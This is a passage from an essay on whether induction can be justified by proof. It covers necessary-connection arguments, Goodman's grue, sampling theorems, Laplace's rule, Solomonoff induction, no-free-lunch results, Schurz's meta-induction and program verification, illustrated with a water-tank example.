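Even if Kant was right, this is too general to support the operator's prediction. If a valve failed and the inflow rose to 3, the surge would also have a cause. Kant accepted that people need experience to discover particular laws. He was also too confident in counting Euclid's geometry as a priori knowledge of physical space, since in Einstein's general theory of relativity, space near a massive body is not Euclidean.

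Laurence BonJour aimed for a weaker conclusion. We can conceive of the next piece of bread being poisonous, so no proof can make it certain that the bread will nourish us, but an a priori argument might still show that it very probably will. BonJour's argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia groups with similar ones by David Armstrong and John Foster, depends on inference to the best explanation, the rule that the best explanation of the evidence is probably true. For example, a fair coin would land heads 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. If a coin does this, a better explanation than chance is that it is biased, in which case it will probably land heads again. BonJour argued that a long and steady record would likewise be too great a coincidence unless something in nature kept it steady, and that the best explanation applies to unobserved cases as well. He held that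 people can see all this a priori.

Beebe (2008), in *Can Rationalist Abductivism Solve the Problem of Induction?*, defends BonJour's claims about probability against many of the usual objections but still finds them deeply problematic. One difficulty is that Gilbert Harman argued that inductive inference is a special case of inference to the best explanation. If he is right, using inference to the best explanation to justify induction would be circular. Another difficulty is that whatever kept past observations regular may have done so only until now. Other philosophers have tried to derive the probability from theorems about sampling or about methods of prediction.

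### Laws as necessary connections

Armstrong's version of the argument shows most clearly what is supposed to make an observed regularity continue. Suppose that every observed thing with property F also had property G. Armstrong held that a law of nature is a relation of necessity between properties, so if a law connects F with G, being F makes a thing G. He divided inductive inference into two steps. The first is an inference to the best explanation, from the fact that all observed Fs have been Gs to a law connecting F with G. The second is a deduction from this law that unobserved Fs are Gs too.

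According to Armstrong, philosophers who follow Hume and think that a law is only a regularity cannot use a law to explain why all observed Fs have been Gs. For them, the law that all Fs are Gs is just the fact that all observed Fs are Gs and all unobserved Fs are Gs. The first half of this fact only restates what needs explaining. The second half does not explain it either, because what happens to the unobserved Fs has no bearing on why the observed ones were Gs.

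Beebee grants, for the sake of argument, that necessary connections explain regularities and that inference to the best explanation is rational. Her objection is that the record, which contains only observed cases, has two possible explanations:

- F and G have been necessarily connected so far.
- F and G are necessarily connected at all times.

An explanation that covers only the times so far and one that covers all times can both explain why the observed Fs were Gs, but only the second implies anything about the next F. To choose the second, Armstrong has to infer "at all times" from "so far", which is an inductive inference.

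A defender of Armstrong could say that a connection that might lapse was never necessary. Beebee replies that, on Armstrong's own theory, which properties are connected is contingent. F and G are not connected in some possible worlds, so it is hard to see why they could not become disconnected in this one. Armstrong even allowed for "cosmic epochs", periods with different laws.

Foster objected that a law restricted to a particular period would be "inherently more puzzling" than one that held at all times, because nothing would explain why one moment was special. Beebee answers that "so far" does not mention any special moment. An injury to their striker, Torres, can be a good explanation of why Liverpool have not scored so far, even though it leaves open when he will return. She adds that people find a change in the laws more puzzling than their continuation only because they expect the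 laws to continue, and the sceptic is asking for a reason to expect this.

The timeless law is simpler than any particular rival, such as a law that lapses next Tuesday. But there are infinitely many possible dates, and the timeless law's simplicity does not by itself show that all its rivals taken together are improbable. Their combined probability depends on the prior someone starts with, and it cannot be settled from the record, which fits every law that lapses in the future.

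Psillos (2017), in *Induction and Natural Necessities*, also rejects the claim that necessary connections solve the problem. Backmann (2022), in *Necessarily the old riddle necessary connections and the problem of induction*, defends Beebee's argument and adds that most everyday inductive inferences do not concern fundamental properties. The prediction about the inflow is one such inference. Even if the laws of physics never changed, a valve could corrode in accordance with them and let in 3 units a minute.

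### Which regularity continues?

Even someone who proved that the future will resemble the past would have to say in what respects, since the two are certain to differ in some. For example, a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far has no reason to expect to be under 40 on all later ones.

Nelson Goodman made this problem precise in 1955 with an invented word, "grue". An emerald is grue if someone observes it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody observes it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. If we infer that all emeralds are green, we expect those first observed after *t* to be green, but if we infer that all emeralds are grue, we expect them to be blue. The two inferences have the same form and use the same evidence, yet their predictions conflict.

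Goodman pointed out that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on the language one starts with, so "grue" cannot be dismissed as artificial just because its definition mentions one. The word "bleen" applies to things that are blue if observed before *t*, and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if observed before *t*, and bleen otherwise", and would think that "green" was the word that mentions a time. Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have often used in past predictions. This describes what people do, but it does not prove that emeralds first observed after *t* will be green.

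A similar problem arises with the tank. One model has an inflow between 0 and 2 at all times. A rival model has the same range until midnight on 31 December and an inflow of exactly 3 from then on. Before that midnight, every measurement that fits one model fits the other. The two-case proof shows that the tank never overflows in the original model, but in the rival model it can. Suppose the level at midnight is 6.5 and the drain is shut. A minute later the level is 9.5. The drain then opens, and with an inflow of 3 and an outflow of 4 the level falls to 8.5 and then to 7.5. The drain shuts again, and in the fourth minute the level passes 10 and the tank overflows. The two proofs are equally rigorous, and logic cannot show which model describes the tank.

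An engineer would dismiss the rival model because nothing in a pump responds to the calendar. This is a good reason, but it comes from experience of pumps. John Norton and Samir Okasha conclude from cases like this that inductive inferences do not all rest on a single uniformity principle. Each depends on a more specific assumption about the world, which is supported by another inductive inference with its own assumption. If they are right, line 5 of Hume's argument is mistaken, and the reasoning he thought was circular is a regress instead. Norton thinks the regress ends harmlessly. Okasha suggests only that an endless regress may be less bad than a circle, while other philosophers think it leaves the sceptic's conclusion largely intact.

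Hume's argument affects the case for induction more than the case for proof. An engineer who supports each assumption with other observations may be reasoning well, but she has not replaced observation with proof at any stage.

### Predictions that follow from mathematics

Some regularities in the physical world do seem to follow from mathematics alone. *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (Lange, 2013) gives the example of a mother who fails whenever she tries to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. She will also fail tomorrow, because 23 is not divisible by 3. Similarly, nobody will ever untie a trefoil knot, the simplest knot in a closed loop, without cutting it.

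Lange's other main example is the city of Königsberg, where seven bridges connected four areas of land. Nobody had managed to cross every bridge exactly once in a single walk when Leonhard Euler considered the problem in 1735. Whenever a walker passes through an area, she arrives by one bridge and leaves by another, so she uses up its bridges in pairs. An area with an odd number of bridges must therefore be where the walk starts or ends, and there can be at most two such areas. All four areas of Königsberg had an odd number of bridges (one had five and the others had three each), so the walk was impossible.

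A less familiar example is that, at every moment, some pair of opposite points on the equator has the same temperature, provided that temperature varies continuously from place to place. To see why, take the temperature at each point on the equator minus the temperature at the opposite point. If this difference is 5 degrees at one point, it is −5 degrees at the opposite point, because the subtraction is reversed. The difference changes continuously between the two points, so it is 0 somewhere between them. Anyone can therefore predict, without weather records, that such a pair will exist at noon next Friday.

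Lange argues that facts of this kind are more necessary than ordinary laws of nature. Different laws of motion would not have helped the mother or the walker. Hume can accept this, because it would be a contradiction for three equal whole numbers to add up to 23. In each case, mathematics establishes a conditional. If someone hands out exactly 23 whole strawberries to three children, the shares are not equal. This will be as true tomorrow as it was yesterday, but it does not establish whether anyone will hand out exactly 23 whole strawberries tomorrow.

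Using the conditional to predict the result of a particular attempt requires facts that mathematics does not provide. *Are Mathematical Explanations Causal Explanations in Disguise?* (Jha, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) discusses a passage in which Lange recognises this. Strawberries do not multiply when someone hands them out, and bridges do not appear or vanish when people walk across other bridges. These are contingent facts about what causes what. Drops of water, by contrast, may merge while someone is sharing them out, so that 23 drops become 21. According to Lange, the contingent facts are part of the question. Someone who asks why nobody could complete the walk already assumes that the bridges stay put, so the answer can be purely mathematical.

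Jha and colleagues reply that this makes it too easy to turn a causal explanation into a mathematical one. Bees build hexagonal honeycombs because natural selection favoured bees that saved wax, and because a hexagonal grid divides a flat surface into equal areas with the least total length of wall. Lange counts this as a causal explanation. But if the question is why bees that build honeycombs with the least wax build hexagonal ones, the mathematical fact alone answers it, and Lange counts the explanation as distinctively mathematical. The fact about natural selection has only moved from the answer to the question. Jha and colleagues make the same objection to the example of temperatures on opposite sides of the Earth, which relies on the physical assumption that temperature varies continuously, and that assumption is not always justified.

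Whichever side is right about explanation, a prediction cannot take the contingent facts for granted. A proof that a tank obeying the model will or won't overflow does not settle whether the operator's tank will overflow next year. The contingent facts are harder to establish for the tank than for the strawberries. The mother can count the strawberries just before she shares them out, and they need to stay the same for only a minute. The operator needs a pump, a sensor and a drain to behave as the model requires for a whole year.

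It can also be hard to tell whether a prediction needs only mathematics and a few simple facts. Lange discusses Peter Lipton's example of someone throwing a handful of sticks spinning into the air. At any moment, more of the sticks will be close to horizontal than close to vertical. This seems to follow from geometry, because a stick can point in many horizontal directions but only two vertical ones. But the prediction also depends on how people throw sticks and how the air pushes them. Lange notes that if every stick spun steadily end over end about a horizontal axis, the sticks would be vertical as often as horizontal.

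Bombing in the Second World War destroyed two of the seven bridges of Königsberg, now called Kaliningrad, and five bridges now stand on the sites that Euler considered. Two of the land areas have three bridges each and the other two have two each, so a walker can cross every bridge exactly once by starting on one island and finishing on the other. Euler's reasoning is still correct, but it no longer implies that the walk is impossible. Someone who understood why every walker in Euler's day had failed could count the bridges in each area again and see that the next walker might succeed, while someone who knew only that they had failed would have had no particular reason to think that losing two bridges would help.

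## Theorems offered as a justification of induction

Hume's argument doesn't rule out proving something weaker than the claim that the future will resemble the past. A theorem might show that predictions from experience are probably true, or that no rival method of prediction could do much better. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have offered theorems of both kinds. Most of these theorems assume conditions that a real tank may not meet.

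### Most large samples match their population

Donald Williams, in 1947, and David Stove, in 1986, argued that a mathematical fact about sampling justifies induction. Campbell and Franklin defend their argument in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction* (2004). It begins with an inference from a known population. If 99 of the 100 balls in a barrel are red, and we know nothing else relevant, we should be 99% confident that the next ball drawn will be red. Now suppose a barrel holds 100,000 balls, a third blue, a third yellow and a third black. The great majority of possible sets of 1,000 balls contain the three colours in roughly equal numbers, so a person who draws 1,000 balls will probably get such a set.

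Williams then reasoned from the sample to the population, since matching works in both directions. Someone who has observed 1,000 ravens has, in effect, drawn one set from a barrel containing every possible set of 1,000 ravens. Most of these sets match the raven population, so the observed set probably does too. If 95% of the observed ravens are black, then probably about 95% of all ravens are black.

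An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 shows how large the majority is. Suppose we make *n* independent observations, each with a value between 0 and 1 and the same expected value. The probability that their average differs from this expected value by ε or more is at most:

2exp(−2nε²)

With *n* = 10,000 and ε = 0.02, Hoeffding's bound is 2exp(−8), or about 0.0007. At least 99.9% of samples of this size match the population to within 2 percentage points, however large the population is. The bound also holds when no item can be drawn twice, and *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2013) gives a tighter one for that case. If the 10,000 items make up half the population, the tighter bound puts the chance of a mismatch at no more than about 2 in 10 million. Stove used samples of 250,000, of which at least 99% match to within 1 point. By Hoeffding's inequality,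 samples of about 26,500 would have been enough for that result.

Seldin (2025) gives the proof in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. For any positive λ, the excess of the observations' total over its expected value is at least nε if and only if exp(λ × excess) is at least exp(λnε). The probability that a nonnegative quantity reaches a positive threshold is at most its expected value divided by the threshold. Because the observations are independent, the expected value of exp(λ × excess) is a product of *n* factors, one per observation. Hoeffding's lemma shows that each factor is at most exp(λ²/8). Setting λ to 4ε gives a bound of exp(2nε² − 4nε²) = exp(−2nε²), and allowing for errors in the other direction doubles this bound.

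The proof requires independent observations, and without independence the result can be false. If a single toss of a fair coin decides the first observation and the other 9,999 are copies of it, the average is always 0 or 1, never near the expected value of 0.5.

### Is the observed sample a typical one?

Critics of Williams and Stove objected that even if most possible samples are representative, this does not show that ours is. Marcus Giaquinto imagined a case in which many ravens are not black but live in remote places and look like other birds. Observers would then probably sample too many black ravens, even though most possible samples are representative. Several critics concluded that the argument works only if the sample is random, which we could know only by induction.

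Campbell and Franklin reply that we do not need to know that a sample is random, as long as we have no reason to think it unrepresentative. Suppose a dog picks the ball from the barrel of 99 red balls and one of another colour. Someone who knows that the dog's owner has trained it to avoid red should not expect a red ball. But the mere possibility of such training is no reason for doubt, since the owner could equally well have trained it to avoid any other colour. They add that the critics reason in the same way. A critic with a large random sample argues that it probably matches the population because most large random samples do. If that inference is acceptable, they say, then so is the inference that a large sample probably matches the population because most large samples do.

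*An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* gives a case where the second inference fails. An urn contains 999 white balls and one black ball, which has a compartment to itself, and a person knows that she is about to draw from that compartment. She will draw a ball from an urn in which 99.9% of the balls are white, yet she should not expect a white one. The paper proves that the inference is reasonable if she also has excellent reasons to think that the selected ball is equally likely to hold any place in some list that begins with all the white balls. For samples, the list must begin with all the representative ones. That condition is close to the randomness the critics asked for, and the paper expresses doubt that even the repaired argument succeeds.

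A sample used for prediction is always known to be unusual in one respect, because all of it comes from the past. Suppose a tank lasts for 20 years, and its drain is open for 30% of the minutes in the first ten years and 50% in the last ten. The drain is then open for 40% of the 20 years, and nearly every set of 10,000 minutes from that whole period gives a figure between 38% and 42%. But nearly every set from the first ten years gives a figure between 28% and 32%, so almost none of these sets match the 20-year figure. The theorem still holds, because sets that lie wholly in the first ten years make up less than one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of all the sets.

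Bipin Indurkhya made a similar objection, that a sample would have to be spread evenly over past and future to support predictions. Campbell and Franklin answer that we have no a priori reason to think a sample bunched together in time is likely to be unrepresentative. They say the conclusion is only probable because the sample might be unrepresentative.

They are right that the operator has no a priori reason to expect a change. But she knows that her large sample comes from the past, and no theorem shows that most large samples from the past match a population that includes the future. That depends on whether the tank keeps behaving as it has. To apply the 99.9% figure to her sample anyway, she needs a rule for reasoning in ignorance, which the mathematics does not provide.

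Ian Hacking and Patrick Maher found another gap, which would remain even if the sample were random. The theorem implies that people who say "my sample matches" will usually be right, but it does not imply that every particular sample probably matches. Someone who already knew that exactly half the balls in a barrel were white, and then drew a sample of 10,000 that was 53% white, would know that this was one of the rare samples that do not match. In general, the probability of a match after we have seen the sample depends on how probable each possible population was beforehand.

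### Exchangeable observations

Pierre-Simon Laplace included these earlier probabilities in his calculation. He considered an urn with an unknown proportion of white balls, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back, and he treated every proportion as equally likely at the start. If *w* of the first *N* draws are white, the probability that the next is white is:

(w + 1) / (N + 2)

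This is Laplace's rule of succession. After 90 white balls in 100 draws, it gives 91/102, or about 0.89.

The rule is easy to derive for a tank that has never overflowed. Let θ be the unknown chance that a minute passes without an overflow. The probability of *n* clean minutes is θⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of θ from 0 to 1. Given *n* clean minutes, the probability of one more is therefore 1/(n + 2) divided by 1/(n + 1), which equals (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 1,000 clean minutes this is 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9%.

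In the same way, the probability that all 525,600 minutes of the following year will be clean is 1,001/526,601, or about 0.2%. This probability approaches 0 as the period gets longer. On Laplace's assumptions, a record that strongly supports a prediction about the next minute provides almost no support for one about the following year.

A different prior would give different figures. Rudolf Carnap studied a family of rules that replace 1 and 2 in Laplace's formula with *k* and 2*k*, where *k* is any positive number. After 100 white balls in 100 draws, the probability that the next ball is white is 0.99 if *k* is 1, but only two thirds if *k* is 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers have given up trying to prove that one prior is correct.

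Laplace also assumed that the urn has a fixed proportion of white balls. Bruno de Finetti showed how an observer can replace this assumption about the urn with one about her own probabilities. Observations are exchangeable for her if the probability she gives to a series of results does not depend on their order. De Finetti proved that if an infinite sequence of yes-or-no observations is exchangeable, there is a probability distribution over numbers θ between 0 and 1 such that the probability of any particular series with *k* yeses in *n* observations is the average value of:

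θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

An observer who regards the sequence as exchangeable must therefore reason as if she were drawing from an urn with a fixed but unknown proportion.

Exchangeability is itself an assumption about the future. It implies that 1,000 clean minutes followed by an overflow are just as probable as an overflow followed by 1,000 clean minutes. An engineer who thinks a valve is corroding should reject this, because she expects overflows to come late rather than early. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes exchangeability as a natural way to formalise Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future.

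The observer also has to decide which descriptions to treat as exchangeable. If she treats "green" as exchangeable for emeralds before and after Goodman's time *t*, she can treat "grue" the same way only if she assigns both the probabilities of independent tosses of a fair coin. No number of green emeralds would then change her expectations about the next one.

### Guarantees for trained programs

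Machine learning researchers use similar theorems to bound how often a trained program will make mistakes on new cases. Training usually selects one prediction rule from many, which adds the risk that the selected rule may have done well on the training cases by luck. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after watching each candidate shoot once. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck.

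Hoeffding's inequality can allow for this. The chance that at least one of *M* rules looks better than it is by ε or more cannot exceed *M* times the bound for a single rule, which is exp(−2nε²). It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's true error rate is at most its error rate on the *n* examples plus:

√(ln(M/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the margin is 1.5 percentage points for one rule and 2.4 points for the best of 1,000 rules. The theorem assumes that the examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same probability distribution.

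Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, assumes only exchangeability. Suppose a program forecasts the tank's level an hour ahead, and the operator has recorded the size of its error on 999 occasions not used in its training. She ranks the errors by size and finds that the 900th smallest is 0.45 units, so she gives the next forecast a range of 0.45 units on either side. If the new error is exchangeable with the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 900, in which case the level will be within the range. This holds however the program makes its forecasts, though a bad program's range will be wide.

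If conditions change, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the old errors were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and a new pump doubles every error. Errors are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the range of 0.45 on either side will contain the level only 45% of the time instead of 90%. Statisticians call such a change a distribution shift. Earlier data can suggest how often these shifts happen, but using that data to predict the next one is another inductive inference.

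Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès showed in 2021 that a forecaster can do without exchangeability by widening the range after each miss and narrowing it after each success. The proportion of misses then approaches the chosen rate whatever happens. This guarantee alone does not make the forecasts useful, because a forecaster who says "any level" nine times out of ten and names an impossible level the tenth time also misses one time in ten.

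### Solomonoff's prior over programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that does not assume the observations are exchangeable. The method represents them as a string of 0s and 1s, where 1 might mean that the inflow exceeded 2 in a given minute. It gives each computer program that prints such a string a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where *L* is the program's length in bits. With a suitable way of coding programs, the weights sum to at most 1. After each observation, the method discards every program whose output does not fit the record. The probability that the next symbol will be 1 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print 1 next.

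Suppose that some program of length *K* prints the entire true sequence. Its weight is 2⁻ᴷ and the method never discards it, so the probability the method gives the true record never falls below 2⁻ᴷ. Each time the method gives the true next symbol a probability of one half or less, the probability of the record falls by at least half, so this can happen at most *K* times. If a 1,000-bit program generates the inflows, the method will never make more than 1,000 such mistakes.

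*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents Solomonoff's method as evidence that general learning is possible if the environment has some structure, even if nobody specifies what kind. The theorem covers a great variety of environments, but it assumes that a program generates the observations or, in a more general version, their probabilities. Nobody can prove this about a pump. The theorem also doesn't determine when the mistakes will happen, so one of the 1,000 could come tomorrow, after years without any.

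The method's predictions also depend heavily on its prior. A program that prints 0s until midnight on 31 December and then prints 1s has to specify the date. If this takes 20 more bits than printing 0s for ever, the program gets about a millionth of the weight and has almost no effect on the prediction. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-bit instruction for "switch at midnight on 31 December", the method would give a surge on that night a much higher probability. The theorem is true for both languages, with a different *K* for each. For this reason, Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, counts Solomonoff's method among those that depend on an assumed prior, and asks for a justification of induction that doesn't depend on one.

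### Putnam's diagonal argument

Nobody can run Solomonoff's method exactly, because no algorithm can compute all its probabilities. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that the methods people can run are also limited.

For any computable method that predicts the next symbol from a finite record of 0s and 1s, there is a computable sequence on which every prediction is wrong. Each symbol of this sequence is the opposite of what the method predicts from the symbols before it. The sequence is computable because anyone who can compute the predictions can compute their opposites.

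For example, suppose the method predicts whichever symbol has been more common so far, and predicts 0 if there is a tie. At the start there is a tie, so it predicts 0 and the first symbol is 1. The method then predicts 1, so the second symbol is 0. The record 10 is another tie, so it predicts 0 and the third symbol is 1. Continuing this way produces 101010…, a simple pattern that the method gets wrong at every step.

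A method that predicts the opposite of the last symbol would quickly succeed on this sequence, but the same construction gives another sequence on which it always fails. Programmers can keep adding methods to handle the failures of earlier ones, but the result is still a computable method, so there is a computable sequence on which it is always wrong.

Putnam's argument does not show that failure is likely in practice. The sequence that defeats a method depends on that method's predictions, and experience suggests that an ordinary pump does not respond to the operator's forecasts.

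### No free lunch

Putnam showed that every method fails on at least one sequence. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, concern how methods compare across all possible sequences. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of previous mornings. Over three days there are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A method must make a prediction for each of the seven records that could precede a breakfast, including the empty one, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible methods.

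Each method is right every time in exactly one history, wrong once in three, wrong twice in another three, and wrong every time in one, because each pattern of right and wrong predictions, such as "right, wrong, right", occurs in exactly one history for a given method. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method is therefore wrong half the time on average, so predicting that the pattern so far will continue works no better than predicting that it will stop.

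Wolpert took such results to show that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that treating all histories as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Each new breakfast is then as likely to be bad as tasty, whatever happened before. Even after 1,000 tasty breakfasts, half of the remaining histories have a bad one next. Laplace also began with equal probabilities, but he gave them to proportions rather than to histories, so his observer learns quickly. Neither choice is neutral, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one over the other.

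Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that no method that uses only data works in every situation. But many standard algorithms also require a model, which here means a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. One can prove in learning theory that such an algorithm does well relative to the model. For example, cross-validation tests rules on data not used to fit them and chooses the one that does best, while "anti-cross-validation" would choose the one that does worst. The two do equally well on average over all possible situations, but cross-validation is provably better under the usual assumptions of learning theory.

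As with the tank, the user needs separate grounds for thinking the model is suitable. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that no general procedure for deciding when a model is adequate could supply these grounds, because any such procedure would rest on assumptions of the same kind, which would need support in turn.

### Schurz's meta-induction

Hans Reichenbach suggested in the 1930s that we might justify induction by showing that it will do as well as any method can, without proving that it will succeed. Since 2008 the philosopher Gerhard Schurz has developed this idea using theorems from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice. Ordinary induction, which he calls object-induction, predicts events from past events. Meta-induction combines the predictions of the available methods according to how successful each has been.

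Suppose the operator has *N* methods for predicting whether the inflow will exceed 1 in the next minute. Each gives a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the distance between this number and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the inflow exceeds 1, and as 0 otherwise. She gives each method a weight of exp(−ηL), where *L* is its total loss so far and η is a fixed positive number, and she predicts the weighted average of their numbers. Her regret is the amount by which her total loss exceeds that of the best method. If she plans for *T* rounds and chooses η suitably, her average regret per round is at most:

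√(ln N / 2T)

For 10 methods and 10,000 rounds, this is √(2.303/20,000), or about 0.011.

The proof tracks the total weight of all the methods, which starts at N because every weight is initially 1. At the end, the total is at least the weight of the best method, exp(−ηL*), where L* is that method's total loss. By Hoeffding's lemma, each round multiplies the total by at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8), where ℓ is the operator's loss in that round. Together, these facts imply that her total regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) makes this √(T ln N / 2), and dividing by T gives the bound.

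The proof applies the lemma to the operator's own weights, not to random observations as in Hoeffding's inequality, so it makes no assumption about how the inflow behaves. The bound holds for the next 10,000 minutes even if the pump fails, the laws of nature change or an enemy chooses the inflow after hearing her forecast. It does require that she can make predictions between 0 and 1. Otherwise, by Putnam's construction, her method can be wrong in every round, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is wrong in at most half of them.

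This is a theorem about the future that needs no inductive premise, but it establishes only how the operator will do in comparison with her ten methods, not how well the best of them will do. If the best method has an average loss of 0.02, hers will be at most about 0.031. If it has an average loss of 0.5, as it would if it always predicted 0.5, hers will be at most 0.511.

The theorem also does not guarantee that a method that has done well so far will continue to do so. Suppose that, over 10,000 rounds, one method is perfect for the first 5,000 and then always wrong, while another does the reverse. Each has an average loss of 0.5. The theorem guarantees that the operator's average loss is at most 0.506, so she does nearly as well as either method. But by round 5,000 she has given almost all the weight to the first method, so she is badly wrong in nearly all of the remaining rounds.

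Critics have asked how the bound can be consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. If all sequences of outcomes are equally likely, every method, including meta-induction, has an expected loss of 0.5 per round. In a sequence where the outcome is always 1, meta-induction soon does far better than a method that always predicts 0. It can never do much worse than that method, so small losses in many sequences must balance its large gains in a few. Wolpert objected that Schurz's position favours a prior on which all frequencies are equally likely, as Laplace assumed. Schurz denies this in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023), saying that meta-induction is not tied to any particular prior. The regret bound supports him, since it holds for each sequence separately, without averaging over them. A prior is relevant to how often meta-induction will do much better than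 its rivals.

Schurz needs a further step to justify ordinary induction, which he calls object-induction. He argues that object-induction has been more successful than its rivals so far, so meta-induction recommends it. This step relies on experience, but Schurz denies that it is circular, because he has already justified meta-induction without assuming that nature is uniform.

Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, disputes the step from meta-induction to object-induction. The theorem's guarantee applies to the weighted average and does not automatically extend to the methods that contribute to it. Henderson objects that Schurz's argument depends on an untenable "approximation condition". Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, concedes her point about the condition but still defends his approach. Even if his defence succeeds, it gives the operator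 a reason to prefer ordinary induction to its rivals, but no reason to think that induction's predictions will probably be true.

Another objection is that the set of methods can change. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, argues that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that still applies when people keep adding new methods. The bound grows slowly with *N*, so having many methods is not much of a problem in itself. For a million methods and 10,000 rounds, the bound is still only about 0.026. But the operator can combine only the methods she already has. If an engineer works out in the 9,000th minute how the pump's motor limits the inflow, and predicts it perfectly from then on, the bound for the original ten methods does not guarantee that the operator will do nearly as well as the engineer in the last 1,000 minutes.

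## What a proof about a program says about the machine that runs it

The operator can learn the pump's limits only by observing pumps. But people wrote the program that decides when to open the drain and defined the language it is written in, so nobody has to discover by experiment what its instructions mean. If proof can establish what any working system will do, it should be easiest for a program.

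### How a correctness proof works

Suppose the tank's sensor is noisy, so the program takes ten readings in quick succession and averages them. It records levels in tenths of a unit, which makes each reading a whole number from 0 to 100. This part of the program adds up the readings r(1) to r(10):

```
total := 0
count := 0
while count < 10:
    count := count + 1
    total := total + r(count)
```

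To prove anything about these lines, we need a semantics, a mathematical definition of what each instruction does. For example, "count := count + 1" raises count by 1 and leaves everything else in memory unchanged. A "while" loop tests its condition and, if the condition holds, runs the indented lines and tests again. We also need a specification, which here is that total equals the sum of all ten readings when the loop ends.

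The proof uses the invariant that *total* is the sum of the first *count* readings and *count* is at most 10. At the start both are 0, so the invariant holds. Each pass through the loop raises *count* by 1 and adds the corresponding reading to *total*, so the invariant still holds. The loop must end because *count* rises on every pass, and it ends only when *count* is no longer below 10. *Count* is then 10, so *total* is the sum of all ten readings.

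In a proof assistant, the programmer states the semantics, the program and the specification as definitions, and the kernel checks the proof. The check is the same whether a person or a machine found the proof.

The theorem applies to the machine only if the semantics matches how the machine computes. The proof above treats total as an ordinary whole number, but a small processor may store it in 8 bits, which can hold only 0 to 255. Larger results wrap around, so 256 becomes 0. If the level is 8.5 units, the ten readings of 85 add up to 850, which the processor stores as 850 − 3 × 256 = 82. The average comes out as 8.2 tenths of a unit instead of 85, and the drain stays shut when it should open. If the semantics had included the wraparound, the proof would have failed at the line that adds the reading, and the programmer would have found the mistake. With 16 bits, which can hold numbers up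 to 65,535, the proof works again because the total never exceeds 1,000.

Some properties still hold when arithmetic wraps around. A presentation by the developers of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, defines a tiny programming language and a program in it that reads a number *b*, copies it to *a*, and then repeatedly doubles *a* and subtracts *b*. The proof shows that *a* always ends equal to *b*. This is still true with 8 bits. If *b* is 200, for example, doubling *a* wraps to 144, and subtracting 200 wraps back to 200.

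The same presentation mentions a case in which the difference between mathematical and machine numbers did harm. Differential privacy protects people in a database by adding random noise to published statistics. The usual privacy proofs concern real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Ilya Mironov showed that an attacker could exploit this difference to recover private data. A later system, SampCert, avoids the problem by drawing noise from discrete distributions, and more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof cover the code that does this.

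### Fetzer's objection

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no improvement in the semantics could completely close the gap between a proof about a program and the behavior of the machine running it. He thought computer scientists were using "program" to mean both an algorithm and its execution on a computer. An algorithm is a logical structure that people can prove theorems about, as they can about numbers, whereas a running program is part of a causal process involving electricity, heat and silicon.

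Fetzer accepted that a proof can be conclusive about an abstract machine, because the machine's rules are true by definition. If the rules state that an instruction adds two numbers, it does. The claim that a physical processor will do the same can be false, and people have to learn from experience whether it is true. A proof that uses this claim as a premise shows only what the processor will do if the claim is true. Fetzer concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform.

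Ten computer scientists, including David Gries and Nancy Leveson, called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter to the journal. They complained that Fetzer had attacked a parody of verification, since researchers in the field did not claim to give absolute guarantees about physical machines. Barwise, whose Fallacy of Identification describes the same confusion, wrote his own article in response to the quarrel.

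People outside the field sometimes took the claim to be stronger than it was. In the 1980s, researchers at the British Ministry of Defence designed a microprocessor called Viper for uses where failure could kill, and its promoters advertised it as formally proved. Charter Technologies, which had bought rights to the design, sued the ministry in 1991, alleging that the advertising had exaggerated what the proofs covered, but went into liquidation before a court could decide the case. Avra Cohn, who had carried out much of the proof work, had already warned in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that logic applies neither to a physical device nor to an intention. A proof connects a description of the device to a description of what people want from it, and either description can be wrong.

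Fetzer's argument is correct, but it also applies to calculations about bridges. An engineer's calculation that a bridge will bear 40 tonnes relies on premises about steel that come from experience, and nobody thinks this makes the calculation worthless. How much the objection matters for programs depends on how often the premises about specifications, compilers and chips turn out to be false. The only way to find out is to examine how verified programs have failed.

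### Proofs that nobody reads

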